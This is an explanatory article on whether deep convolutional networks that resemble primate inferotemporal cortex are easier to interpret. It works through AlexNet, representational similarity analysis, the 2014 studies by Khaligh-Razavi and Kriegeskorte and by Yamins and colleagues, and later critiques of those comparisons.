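# Does resemblance to monkey visual cortex make a deep network easier to understand?

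## What is being claimed when a network is said to work like visual cortex?

A deep neural network learns a task from examples by adjusting the strengths of millions of connections between simple processing elements. Since 2012 such networks have been the leading way to get a computer to name the object in a photograph. Inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a region along the lower side of the brain, supports object recognition in monkeys and humans. Two studies, one by Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte and one by Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), found that activity inside these networks resembles or predicts activity in IT better than earlier models did. A later review, *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition* (2023), describes such networks as by far the leading models of how the primate brain recognises objects.

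Neuroscientists wanted to use the networks as models of the brain, but the resemblance might also help people understand the networks themselves. Deep networks have a reputation as black boxes because a training procedure, rather than an engineer, set their connections. If a network works like visual cortex, it may be easier to understand than that reputation suggests. Whether it is depends on what exactly the network shares with the cortex, and on what it would mean to understand either of them.

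### The ventral pathway and how researchers record from it

Signals from the eye reach the cortex at the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. Information about what is in view then passes through areas V2 and V4 to IT, the highest purely visual stage, along a route called the ventral pathway. Each neuron in the pathway responds to light from only a limited part of the scene, its receptive field, and these fields grow from one area to the next. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018) give the textbook account of the pathway in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, a survey of methods for visualising networks. In this account, when a face is in view, V1 neurons respond to edges and lines, V2 and V4 neurons to shapes, and IT neurons to the entire face.

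Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, traces the idea behind the networks to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from V1 in cats in the mid-twentieth century. They found simple cells, which respond to a bar at one angle in one place, and complex cells, which keep the preferred angle but respond to the bar at several nearby places. They concluded that a complex cell probably collects input from several simple cells with the same preferred angle and slightly different locations. IT neurons tolerate much more variation and can keep their preference for an object as its position, size and pose change. IT also contributes to recognition, since damage to it on both sides of the brain impairs object recognition in macaques, and similar damage in people can leave them unable to recognise what they see.

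In macaques, researchers insert electrodes into the cortex and count the electrical spikes of single neurons, or of small clusters, while the animal looks at a series of images. A neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next, so they show each image many times and average the responses. The result is a table with a row for each image, a column for each recording site and a firing rate in each entry. In humans, researchers mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Its smallest unit of measurement, the voxel, is typically a few millimetres across and contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. A network can therefore resemble human IT as measured by fMRI even if none of its units behaves like a single neuron there.

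### One image in a convolutional network

Most of the networks in this research are convolutional networks, and the usual example is AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The competition used over a million photographs in a thousand object categories. AlexNet has eight layers and, by Qin and colleagues' count, about 650,000 artificial neurons and 60 million adjustable parameters. Kriegeskorte (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks*, calls the artificial neurons "units" to distinguish the highly abstract model from biological reality.

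Take a photograph of a pale dog in front of a dark hedge. AlexNet receives it as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. The first layer holds 96 filters. Each filter is a small block of weights, 11 by 11 positions in three colours, which makes 363 weights in all. The network lays a filter over a patch of the photograph, multiplies each weight *w* by the pixel value *x* beneath it, and adds up the products together with a constant *b*:

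*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₃₆₃*x*₃₆₃

The unit's output is *z* if *z* is positive and zero otherwise, a threshold called rectification. Suppose a filter has positive weights in its left half and negative weights in its right half. The two halves cancel over the evenly dark hedge, so the output is close to zero. The sum is large where the pale dog is on the left and the hedge is on the right. At the dog's other flank, where the hedge is on the left, the sum is negative and the threshold turns it into zero. The filter thus works as a template for one kind of edge, which is how Shahroudnejad (2021) describes it in *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks*.

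The network slides the filter across the whole photograph to produce a map of where that edge occurs. Every position in the map shares the same weights, so researchers often treat the whole map, or channel, as one unit. Stacking layers helps only if there is a nonlinear step, such as the threshold, between them. Kriegeskorte explains that without one, two layers with weight matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ do exactly what a single layer with the matrix *W*₁*W*₂ would do.

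The next step is pooling, which commonly divides each map into blocks of 2 by 2 values and keeps only the largest value in each block, so a small shift of the dog often leaves the result unchanged. The likeness to complex cells is deliberate. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima turned Hubel and Wiesel's two cell types into a layered model, the Neocognitron, the forerunner of today's convolutional networks. Lindsay concludes from this history that the stacked stages and growing receptive fields cannot show that a network computes as the visual system does, because engineers built them in. Evidence for that has to come from similarities that nobody engineered.

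The second layer applies its own filters to the first layer's maps, and its units respond to combinations of edges, such as corners and curves. Deeper layers repeat the operation, and the visualisations that Qin and colleagues reproduce include units for faces, wheels and bottles. After five convolutional layers, AlexNet has two layers in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The second of these represents the photograph as 4,096 numbers. The final layer computes a score for each of the thousand categories as a weighted sum of those numbers, and the network chooses the category with the highest score.

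This last step is a linear readout. It can succeed only if the earlier layers already represent images in a way that lets a weighted sum separate dogs from everything else. Researchers apply the same test to the brain. They replace the 4,096 numbers with the firing rates of recorded IT neurons, fit the weights on some images, and check whether the weighted sums can be used to identify the object in others. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) compared macaque IT and networks on object recognition and found that the latest networks performed as well as the recorded neurons.

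Training sets the network's weights automatically. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the network's error on labelled photographs, and the training program then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. This process produces the edge filters and everything in the layers above them. AlexNet therefore computes its score for the dog from 4,096 quantities to which no one assigned a meaning.

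### Two things that "interpretable" can mean

One way to interpret such a network is to find out what each unit responds to. Legibility is how well people can tell what a unit or feature responds to, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents by one unit or by a direction across many. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) scores legibility by how well units match human concepts. The method uses images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to concepts such as a colour, a material or an object. For each unit, it finds the image regions where activity is in the unit's top 0.5 per cent, then divides the area where these regions overlap a concept by the total area the two cover. According to Qin and colleagues, a unit counts as a detector for the concept if this ratio exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, so a "dog"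 unit may miss most of the dog pixels or respond largely to other things. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) instead uses crowd-sourced judgments of the units themselves to test whether a computed measure of image similarity can replace human judgments, and finds that it does so best in early layers.

Mechanistic understanding, by contrast, means knowing which computations inside a network produce its outputs, well enough to predict the effect of changing them. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning borrow from each other, contrasts the search for relationships between computing elements inside a system with older work that related only inputs to outputs. The essay also reports that, in the worst case, the number of silencing experiments needed for a comprehensive account of a network's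 circuits grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The 4,096 units before AlexNet's readout alone form 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible subsets to silence.

It is possible to know what a unit responds to without knowing how it affects the network's output, and vice versa. Even if all 4,096 units had accurate labels, such as "ear", "fur" or "leaves", an investigator would still have to trace weights or silence units to learn whether AlexNet recognises the dog by its fur or by the hedge behind it. Conversely, the investigator could measure exactly how much one unit adds to the dog score without being able to describe what the unit responds to.

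Neuroscientists use the word "mechanistic" in yet another way. Lindsay adopts a definition in which a functional model only matches a system's outputs, while a mechanistic model also has components that correspond to the system's physical parts. AlexNet could meet that definition, with its layers standing for V1, V2, V4 and IT, even if nobody knew how AlexNet works. When neuroscientists call a network a model of IT, or an interpretation of it, they are using the network to explain the cortex. Lindsay's review accordingly discusses what people can learn about biological vision by understanding and experimenting on networks. Anyone who hopes to make a network less opaque by pointing to its likeness to IT needs to use the cortex to explain the network instead. A similarity between two systems can help people understand one of them only if they already understand the other independently.

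### The inference in four steps

To get from a resemblance to IT to an interpretable network, four claims have to hold:

1. The network matches IT.
2. The match reaches the network's individual units, and not only the population as a whole.
3. IT's neurons are themselves understood, or at least legible to people.
4. That understanding carries over to the network.

Any match between a network and IT holds for a particular measure, set of images and period of time. Timing matters because the ventral pathway has many backward and sideways connections, whereas AlexNet passes signals only forwards. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) found that forward-only networks explained less than 20 per cent of the variance in IT responses between 150 and 200 milliseconds after an image appeared. For many of the harder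 images, the object could first be identified from the recorded IT neurons during that same interval. A network can therefore score well on the early part of the response without explaining this later processing.

Two populations can have the same distances between their responses even when their individual units respond differently. Suppose two neurons respond to a dog with (1, 0) and to a car with (0, 1), measured relative to their baselines. The first could be labelled "dog" and the second "car". Now suppose two units in a network respond to the dog with (0.71, 0.71) and to the car with (−0.71, 0.71). The distance between dog and car is 1.41 in both pairs, so they match perfectly on distance, but the second unit responds identically to both objects and deserves neither label. Evidence about single units therefore has to come from comparing them one at a time. *'Artiphysiology' reveals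 V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* reports such a comparison, in which AlexNet was shown 362 simple shapes that earlier experimenters had shown to macaques. Many of its units would pass for good examples of V4 neurons that respond to the curvature of an object's outline. The result concerns V4, one stage before IT, and falls some way short of covering all the units.

In 2014, Yamins and colleagues built their model partly because neural encoding in the higher areas of the ventral pathway, including IT, "remains poorly understood". The network was meant to help explain IT. If IT is still poorly understood, resembling it does little to make a network easier to understand.

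The transfer could also fail because of how the network represents features. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) points to research on superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many units. Together with older work on sparse coding, this research suggests that representations in artificial networks are denser and more tangled than those in the brain, which might make them harder to interpret. People could then interpret an IT neuron but not the network units that jointly predict its activity.

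No author appears to have defended all four claims together, though several works come close to parts of the argument. *Brain-Score*, which introduced a widely used ranking of networks by their similarity to the brain, starts from the premise that the most functionally similar networks "will contain mechanisms that are most like those used by the brain". This premise makes similar function a sign of similar mechanism, but it does not cover whether people understand the mechanism in either the network or the brain.

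*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) comes closest to an explicit statement, proposing that aligning networks with neuroanatomy "might lead to more compact, interpretable and, most importantly, functionally brain-like" networks. Its test case is CORnet-S, a network with four computational areas named after V1, V2, V4 and IT. The McGovern Institute's *tidying up deep neural networks* (2020) contrasts those few areas with the complexity of other leading networks. The 2019 paper reports a compact design, 73.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and a record score for predicting neural firing and behaviour, but none of these measures legibility or mechanistic understanding. A network with four labelled parts may also be easier to study simply because it is small and tidy, regardless of how well it matches IT.

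*Feature representations useful for predicting image memorability* (2023) makes a weaker suggestion, calling brain similarity "a plausible approach for exploring feature representations" in convolutional networks. It relies on the finding that networks that recognize objects better also resemble IT more. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) found the opposite trend among newer and more accurate networks.

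Surveys of network visualisation also compare networks to visual cortex, but more loosely. Qin and colleagues write that visualisation helps people interpret a network's features because it "utilizes the human visual cortex system as a reference". They mainly mean that researchers look for the stimulus that excites a unit most, as physiologists do with neurons, and that pictures of what excites the units show a progression from edges to whole objects, which they liken to visual cortex. The method works on any unit, whether or not the network matches IT. Their 75 references include none of the 2014 studies that measured networks against IT, and they concede that some of the pictures remain uninterpretable.

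Shahroudnejad likens only the first layer to human vision, because both detect oriented edges. First-layer filters are easy to read because they apply directly to pixels, so anyone can display their weights as small colour images, and not because of this resemblance. Displaying second-layer weights the same way yields patterns that Shahroudnejad calls "not quite understandable", and the layers that researchers compare with IT are deeper still.

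## What did Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte find?

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, compared activity in human and monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex with 37 ways of representing images. AlexNet's deeper layers came closer to IT than any older model of vision they tried, but no layer matched human IT as well as the data allowed. They achieved a full match with a new representation, which they built from the network's features and adjusted to fit IT.

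Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte compared the models with the brain using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which needs no weights linking units to brain responses. They could not pair units with neurons, because nobody knows which unit, if any, corresponds to which neuron. Predicting each brain response from a weighted sum of units would have required a weight for every combination of unit and response, and the largest model had 2,904,000 units.

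### From responses to a score

In RSA, researchers first take each system separately and calculate how different its response patterns are for every pair of images. They collect the results in a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). The 2014 study measured the difference as 1 − *r*, where *r* is the Pearson correlation between the two patterns. Suppose a picture of a dog evokes 10, 2 and 6 spikes per second in three neurons, and a picture of a horse evokes 20, 4 and 12. The horse pattern is double the dog pattern, so *r* is 1 and the dissimilarity is 0. Unrelated patterns have a dissimilarity of about 1, and exactly opposite patterns have a dissimilarity of 2.

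Each row and column of an RDM stands for an image, so RDMs for the same images have the same shape whether they come from three neurons, 4,096 units or a few hundred voxels. Researchers can compare any two of them entry by entry.

Take four images, of a dog, a horse, a car and a chair. They form six pairs, so each RDM contains six dissimilarities. With invented values, the two RDMs might look like this:

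| Pair of images | Brain | Network |
|---|---|---|
| dog and horse | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| car and chair | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| horse and car | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| dog and car | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| horse and chair | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| dog and chair | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte scored the agreement between RDMs with Kendall's tau-a, which depends only on the order of the values. Six dissimilarities can be paired with one another in 15 ways. In both columns the dog is closer to the horse than to the car, so those two dissimilarities are concordant. The brain column puts dog and horse closer together than car and chair, while the network column has the reverse order, so those two are discordant. The dissimilarity between dog and car is also out of order with two others, horse and chair, and dog and chair. That makes 3 discordant pairs and 12 concordant ones:

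tau-a = (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6

A score of 1 means the two systems order all the dissimilarities identically, and unrelated RDMs score about 0. Tied values count in the denominator but add nothing to the numerator, which lowers the scores of crude models that assign the same dissimilarity to many pairs of images. Other correlation measures can rank such a model above the true one. The 96 images in the 2014 study give 4,560 dissimilarities and about 10.4 million pairs of dissimilarities.

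Even a perfect model of IT would score below 1, since fMRI measurements are noisy and people's brains differ. The noise ceiling is an estimate of what a perfect model would score. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, which set out the procedure, a model's score is the average of its correlations with each person's RDM. Researchers find the ceiling's upper bound by searching for the RDM with the highest possible average, which no model can beat. For the lower bound, they correlate each person's RDM with the average of everyone else's, then average those correlations. A perfect model should score at least this high, because it should predict a person's RDM at least as well as an average of a few other people's noisy RDMs does.

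For human IT, the ceiling ranged from 0.26 to 0.48. If there are no ties, those scores correspond to 63 and 74 per cent of pairs being in the same order. The range is wide because the data came from only four people, and a model that scores anywhere within it counts as fully explaining the data. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* correctly interprets such a result as meaning that the model cannot be rejected with the available data, and that more data would be needed to reveal its remaining faults.

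### Thirty-seven representations and 96 images

The images were colour photographs of single objects on a grey background. Half showed the faces and bodies of people and animals, and half showed inanimate things, both natural and artificial. The brain data came from earlier experiments. Four people had each viewed the images in two fMRI sessions, for 300 milliseconds per image. Other researchers had recorded from 674 cells in the IT cortex of two monkeys, which saw 92 of the images for 105 milliseconds each.

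Twenty-seven of the representations came from older models. Some were very simple, such as the object's silhouette or a histogram of its colours. Others imitated the ventral pathway, among them HMAX, a layered model based on Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells. Sixteen of the 27 involved no training, nine learned from images without labels, and two learned from 884 labelled images. The researchers also joined all 27 into one combined representation. The remaining nine were the eight layers of AlexNet, which was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, and the representation fitted to IT.

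| Representation | Human IT (tau-a) | Monkey IT (tau-a) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single older model (a version of HMAX) | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| All 27 older models combined | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, layer 7 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| AlexNet, layer 8 (category scores) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Remixed and reweighted AlexNet features | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.26 to 0.48 | no estimate |

The match to IT rose fairly steadily through AlexNet's own layers, from layer 1 to a peak at layer 7, which has 4,096 units and comes just before the category scores. Layer 7's advantage over the combined older models was statistically significant for human IT but not for monkey IT. A tau-a of 0.24 means that the network and a person's IT order about 62 per cent of pairs of dissimilarities the same way, where chance would give 50. The monkey scores have no estimated ceiling, because the method for estimating one needs more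 than two individuals.

The drop at layer 8 counts against the idea that layers matching IT more closely are also easier to interpret. Layer 8 is the only layer whose units have meanings that people chose in advance, one ImageNet category each, yet it matches human IT about half as well as layer 7.

Categories account for much of what the older models missed. In IT, human and animal faces form one cluster even though they look very different, and inanimate things of every shape form another. To measure this, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte fitted each RDM with a weighted sum of ten simple RDMs, each marking one category, such as faces or artificial objects. Their categoricality index is the share of the RDM's variance that this fit explains. Human IT had an index of 0.4, whereas every older model, and the combination of them, scored below 0.16 at equal noise levels.

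AlexNet's layers were also significantly less categorical than IT. Layer 7 separated human faces from animal faces, and artificial objects from natural ones, more strongly than IT did, but it separated animate from inanimate things, and faces from bodies, less strongly.

Yet layer 7 did contain the information about what is animate. A linear classifier using the layer's activity sorted held-out images into animate and inanimate with 96 per cent accuracy, against 76 per cent for the combined older models. The researchers had presented an earlier stage of this work at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience meeting, in 2013. The title of their abstract said that models that better explain IT also categor ­ise better, but that all models fail at both. This was still true of the 27 older models in the 2014 paper. AlexNet did not fail at categorising, which leaves the question of why a layer that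 separates animate from inanimate things so well still fell short of IT.

### Remixing and reweighting

Perhaps the layer has the right features in the wrong proportions. For example, a representation might have 100 features, one of which is 1 for every animal and 0 for everything else. If the other 99 together add about 50 to the squared distance between any two images, two animals are about 50 apart and an animal and a car are about 51 apart, a difference that hardly shows in the RDM. Multiplying the animal feature by 10 raises the squared distance between the animal and the car to about 150. This adds no information, but the RDM now has two obvious clusters.

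Changing the strength of existing features in this way is reweighting. Remixing means creating new features as weighted sums of old ones. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte remixed first. They trained three linear classifiers on layer 7, using 884 labelled images that were not in the test set, to separate animate from inanimate things, faces from everything else, and bodies from everything else. Each classifier's output became a new feature. They then looked for the combination of the eight layers and three new features whose RDM came closest to that of human IT. With squared distances, the RDM of a weighted combination is itself a weighted sum of RDMs:

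*D* = *w*₁*D*₁ + *w*₂*D*₂ + … + *w*₁₁*D*₁₁

Here *D*₁ to *D*₈ belong to the layers, *D*₉ to *D*₁₁ belong to the new features, and no weight may be negative. The researchers fitted the 11 weights on 88 images, predicted the dissimilarities among the other 8, and repeated this until they had predictions for all the images. The result scored 0.38 for human IT, well inside the noise ceiling, and its categoricality no longer differed significantly from IT's. It also scored 0.40 for monkey IT, although the weights came from human data. Both scores exceed the correlation between the human and monkey RDMs. Noise in the two sets of recordings reduces that correlation.

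The same procedure did not help the older models. With 31 weights and three classifiers of their own, they reached 0.13 for human IT, slightly worse than the plain combination. Flexible fitting alone therefore does not explain AlexNet's improvement, and the network must contain features that the older models lack.

In one intermediate result, the animate/inanimate feature, a single number per image, scored 0.25 for human IT by itself, while all 4,096 units of layer 7 together scored 0.24. On this set of images, a system can therefore approach the noise ceiling by getting one broad distinction right, so a good score does not guarantee that it matches IT on finer distinctions.

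The need for fitting also limits what IT can reveal about AlexNet. The network's final layer uses the original layer 7, not the fitted representation, which exists only in the researchers' analysis. Someone who used IT as a guide to the original layer would expect the division between animate and inanimate objects to dominate it, and would underestimate how sharply it separates human faces from animal faces. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, where the work began, published a short summary titled *Deep convolutional neural net model explains IT object representational space*, which mentions the remixing only in its text. Other networks show the mismatch too. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, a later study of a range of networks, fitting improved the match with human IT by 124 per cent.

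It is less clear how much the proportions matter to what a network does. If one layer multiplies a feature by 10 and the next divides the corresponding weights by 10, the RDM changes but the output doesn't. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses this effect in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no threshold between them. Some types of solution to a task allow the pattern of similarities to vary, and RSA scores between such solutions fluctuate unpredictably even when the networks compute the same function. RSA tracks function reliably only when the type of solution allows a single pattern. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds that two systems with identical features can have arbitrarily different RDMs if they contain different numbers of copies of each feature. Layer 7's modest score might therefore understate how much the layer has in common with IT.

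The opposite error is also possible. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) used small networks whose tasks the experimenters knew exactly, and found that RSA scores did not reflect the networks' shared tasks as they ideally would. Some features dominated the representations and therefore the scores. An RDM shows which features take up the most room in a representation, but those may not matter most to the output.

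Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte warned against overinterpreting the full match. Their images did not vary in position, size or clutter. AlexNet has no recurrent connections, which probably help shape the IT response. And a representation that reaches the noise ceiling may still differ from IT in ways that data from four people cannot reveal.

RSA compares whole populations, so the study provides no evidence that any unit in AlexNet behaves like any neuron in IT. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte also did not test the network's legibility or anyone's mechanistic understanding of it. Their results bear only on the first of the four claims in the inference from resemblance to interpretability.

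### Does the match depend on labels?

The paper's title also claims that supervision, meaning training on images that people have labelled, is what produces an IT-like representation. The evidence was that models trained without labels, or with only a few hundred, lacked IT's categories, whereas AlexNet had at least some of them. But AlexNet was also deeper than the older models and had learned from over a thousand times as many images. The comparison included no deep network trained on a million photographs without labels, so it could not show that the labels made the difference. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte conceded that nobody could prove that every unlabelled model must fail, and they suggested that a growing animal might get the equivalent of labels from context, such as the sounds and movements that go with a thing.

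Contrastive learning produced networks of the missing kind within a few years. It doesn't require anyone to label what the photographs show. In a typical version, a training program makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and adjusts the network so that the two copies produce similar outputs and different photographs produce different ones.

Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream*, found that networks trained without labels predicted the responses of neurons in several areas of the ventral pathway as well as the best supervised networks did, or better. The networks developed brain-like representations even when trained only on video from cameras worn on children's heads. The researchers measured how accurately the networks predicted neural responses and did not use RSA, so the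 scores are not comparable with those of 2014. The results do undermine the idea that labels are necessary for brain-like representations. However, adding a small number of labels made the networks' pattern of errors substantially more like people's.

Networks also turned out not to need labels to learn the categories that the older unlabelled models had missed. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports that networks trained on a wide variety of unlabelled images develop units that prefer particular categories, such as faces. These units predicted responses in the human brain's face-selective regions better than a network trained only on faces did. Disabling different groups of units impaired the network in different ways. This last experiment goes beyond the 2014 study because it tests what the units do for the network as well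 as what they resemble.

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained networks from scratch on very coarse labels. To make the labels, they took an existing network's representation of ImageNet, found the direction along which the images varied most, and split the images at the median into two classes. Splitting along the next direction as well gave four classes, and a third split gave eight. In RSA comparisons, networks trained on as few as eight classes matched macaque IT and the higher human visual areas as well as networks trained on the usual thousand categories, and sometimes better. Eight equally common classes provide three bits per image, compared with about ten for a thousand.

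Only some crude labels worked. Classes based on raw pixel statistics gave networks that matched IT less well than an untrained network did. The successful labels worked partly because of the networks that supplied them, although hand-made broad categories produced similar results. This fits Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's finding that they had to strengthen broad divisions in AlexNet after training. Training on broad divisions appears to achieve something similar from the start. Together, these later results largely undermine the claim that IT-like representations require detailed labels, though the 2014 scores remain valid.

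### Can the choice of images produce the match?

Another criticism does concern the scores. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) argue that two systems can have similar RDMs while responding to entirely different properties of the images, if those properties are confounded, meaning they vary together across the image set.

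Their simplest demonstration describes each image by two numbers. One category clusters around the point (1, 8) and another around (8, 1). One system compares images by the distance between their points, and another by the angle between them as seen from the origin. The centres of the clusters are 9.9 units and 76 degrees apart, so both systems separate the categories and their RDMs agree closely. If the clusters are instead centred at (1, 1) and (8, 8), they are still 9.9 units apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, so the angle between their centres is zero. The RDMs no longer agree, although neither system has changed.

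Dujmović and colleagues then added a single pixel to each image from the 2014 study, in a position that depended on the image's category. The pixels for animate categories were close together and far from those for inanimate ones, and the pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. Networks trained on these images classified them almost perfectly but failed when the pixel was absent, so they had learned little besides its position. Their RDMs nevertheless correlated with the study's human IT data as strongly as those of a network trained on ordinary photographs. When the researchers placed the pixels at random, the correlation fell significantly. A similar experiment with monkey IT, using a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, also produced scores as high as a normal network's.

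Such a network is easy to understand because it outputs the position of one pixel. But anyone who interpreted it by analogy with IT would wrongly conclude that it represents faces and bodies. A high RSA score can therefore lead people to explain a network incorrectly.

The experiment shows that the score can mislead, but not whether it did so in 2014. The people in the scanner never saw the added pixels, and the networks matched IT only on images that contained them. In the original study, people and networks received the same photographs. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether existing image sets contain such confounds or whether these drive the published results. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a later and shorter statement of the objection, gives a reason to suspect that they do. It reports that networks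 with high RSA scores fail to reproduce the results of most vision experiments in psychology.

Kriegeskorte and Jörn Diedrichsen answer part of this criticism by arguing that the distances between IT's response patterns are worth studying in their own right, because brain areas that receive signals from IT can use those distances however the patterns are spread over neurons. Some philosophers go further and hold that a representation gets its content from how similar it is to other representations. On that view, two systems with the same RDM represent the images alike by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that even then the similarity may disappear with a new set of images. The definition would also not settle whether a system recognises objects by shape or by how their surfaces reflect light, and a person trying to understand a network needs to know such things.

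Researchers have found at least one confound in practice, in work that predicts neurons' responses instead of comparing RDMs. In *MindSet*, Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) cite a finding by Malhotra and Bowers that Brain-Score's predictions for V4 and IT depend more on the background than on the object. Biscione and colleagues' remedy is to use image sets based on 30 psychological findings, in which the experimenter changes one property at a time.

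The background cannot explain the 2014 scores, because every object appeared on plain grey. Colour and outline might, since Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte noted that the animate objects tended to share similar colours and rounded shapes. Among their older models, the colour histogram and the silhouette each scored 0.09 for human IT, and a standard description of texture scored 0.08. Simple resemblance in any one of these properties therefore falls well short of layer 7's 0.24. The network could still have learned to exaggerate whichever differences in colour, outline or texture separate the categories.

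## Do networks that recognise objects better resemble IT more?

Networks that recognise objects better generally match IT more closely. Among the most accurate networks, however, the match has stopped improving, and some researchers find that it is getting worse. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) supplied the original evidence for a link in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, which compared thousands of networks with recordings from macaque IT. Unlike Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, they fitted weights to predict brain responses from network units, and they used far more images and much smaller networks.

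### Predicting a neuron from a network's units

Linear predictivity is how well a weighted sum of a network's units predicts a recorded neuron's responses to new images. Researchers start with one recording site in the brain and one layer of the network. They present the same images to both and set some of the images aside. On the rest, they look for the weights *w* and the constant *b* that bring the sum

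*ŷ* = *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

as close as possible to the site's firing rate, where *z*₁ to *z*ₙ are the activities of the layer's units. They then freeze the weights, calculate *ŷ* for the images they set aside, and compare the results with the recorded rates.

Testing on new images is essential because, if a layer has more units than there are images used for fitting, some set of weights will usually reproduce every recorded response exactly, including the noise, but predict responses to new images poorly. Many later studies also make this overfitting less likely by penalising large weights or compressing the layer to a few dimensions before fitting.

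The next step corrects for noise. Suppose the predictions account for 30 per cent of the variance in a site's responses, but only 60 per cent of the total variance repeats when the animal sees the same images again. No model could predict the remaining 40 per cent, so the site's score is 30/60, or half of the explainable variance. The network's score for IT is the median over all the sites. Some researchers report the correlation between predicted and recorded responses instead of its square, which makes the same result look better because a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to only 49 per cent of the variance.

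Unlike RSA, linear predictivity fits separate weights for each site, so a feature that barely affects a layer's RDM can still predict a neuron well. This fitting corrects the kind of wrong proportions that lowered the RSA score of AlexNet's layer 7. But a high score is weak evidence about individual units, since the prediction may mix hundreds of them.

### Thousands of candidate networks

Yamins and colleagues used 5,760 images of 64 computer-modelled objects in eight categories, such as cars, chairs and faces. The objects varied in position, size and pose, and appeared on cluttered, unrelated backgrounds. Two macaques saw each image for 100 milliseconds while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT. Yamins and colleagues then tried to predict the firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.

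The candidate networks were convolutional and had one to three layers. Fifty-seven settings determined features such as the number of layers, the thresholds and the size of the receptive fields. The filter weights were random numbers within limits set by some of these settings, whereas AlexNet had learned its filters from examples. To measure recognition, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each network's output and tested how well it sorted new images into the eight categories.

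Among 2,016 networks with randomly chosen settings, accuracy correlated with IT predictivity at 0.55. Among another 2,043, whose settings were adjusted by an automatic search to raise accuracy without using neural data, the correlation was 0.78. No individual setting correlated with IT predictivity nearly as strongly as accuracy did. This is evidence against simpler explanations, such as that the better networks merely had receptive fields of the right size.

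A further search adjusted the settings of 1,876 networks to predict IT directly, but it produced no better predictors of IT than the search for accuracy had. At least among networks of this kind, selecting for recognition therefore worked as well for finding IT-like networks as selecting for likeness to IT.

The researchers then searched for a larger network that could handle difficult images. They used different objects, categories and backgrounds in the search from those in the test images, so that success on the test would reflect general ability. They found a four-layer network with 1,250 outputs, called HMO after the search procedure, hierarchical modular optimisation. It recognised objects as well as the recorded IT sites did, even when position, size and pose varied widely. It predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model.

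Yamins and colleagues also built an RDM from HMO's predictions for all the sites, and it matched the RDM of the recorded population almost as closely as noise allowed. So a model can miss half of the explainable variance at a typical site and still reproduce almost all of the similarity structure in the population's responses. Yamins and colleagues suggest that much of the missing variance may not matter for recognition, though it does matter for explaining single neurons.

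### A model that knows every label

Yamins and colleagues tested whether any system that sorts objects correctly might predict IT responses, since IT neurons prefer certain categories. They used ideal observers, including a hypothetical model with perfect access to every image's category label. This model predicted IT responses better than chance but significantly less well than HMO did.

A model given only an image's category label cannot capture any variation in a site's response within that category. Suppose a site fires at 20 spikes per second for cars seen from the front and at 4 for cars seen from the side, and each view makes up half of the car images. The model must make the same prediction for both views, and the best one is 12. A network that works from the pixels can distinguish the two views and may predict both rates.

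The ideal observer makes no recognition errors, yet its IT score falls well below the trend linking accuracy to predictivity in real networks. High accuracy is therefore not enough to produce an IT-like representation. Yamins and colleagues conclude that accuracy and the layered architecture together produce one. The control also makes HMO's score more informative, because even an observer with complete knowledge of the categories scored lower than the network, whereas in the earlier RSA comparison one animate/inanimate feature did as well as all of layer 7.

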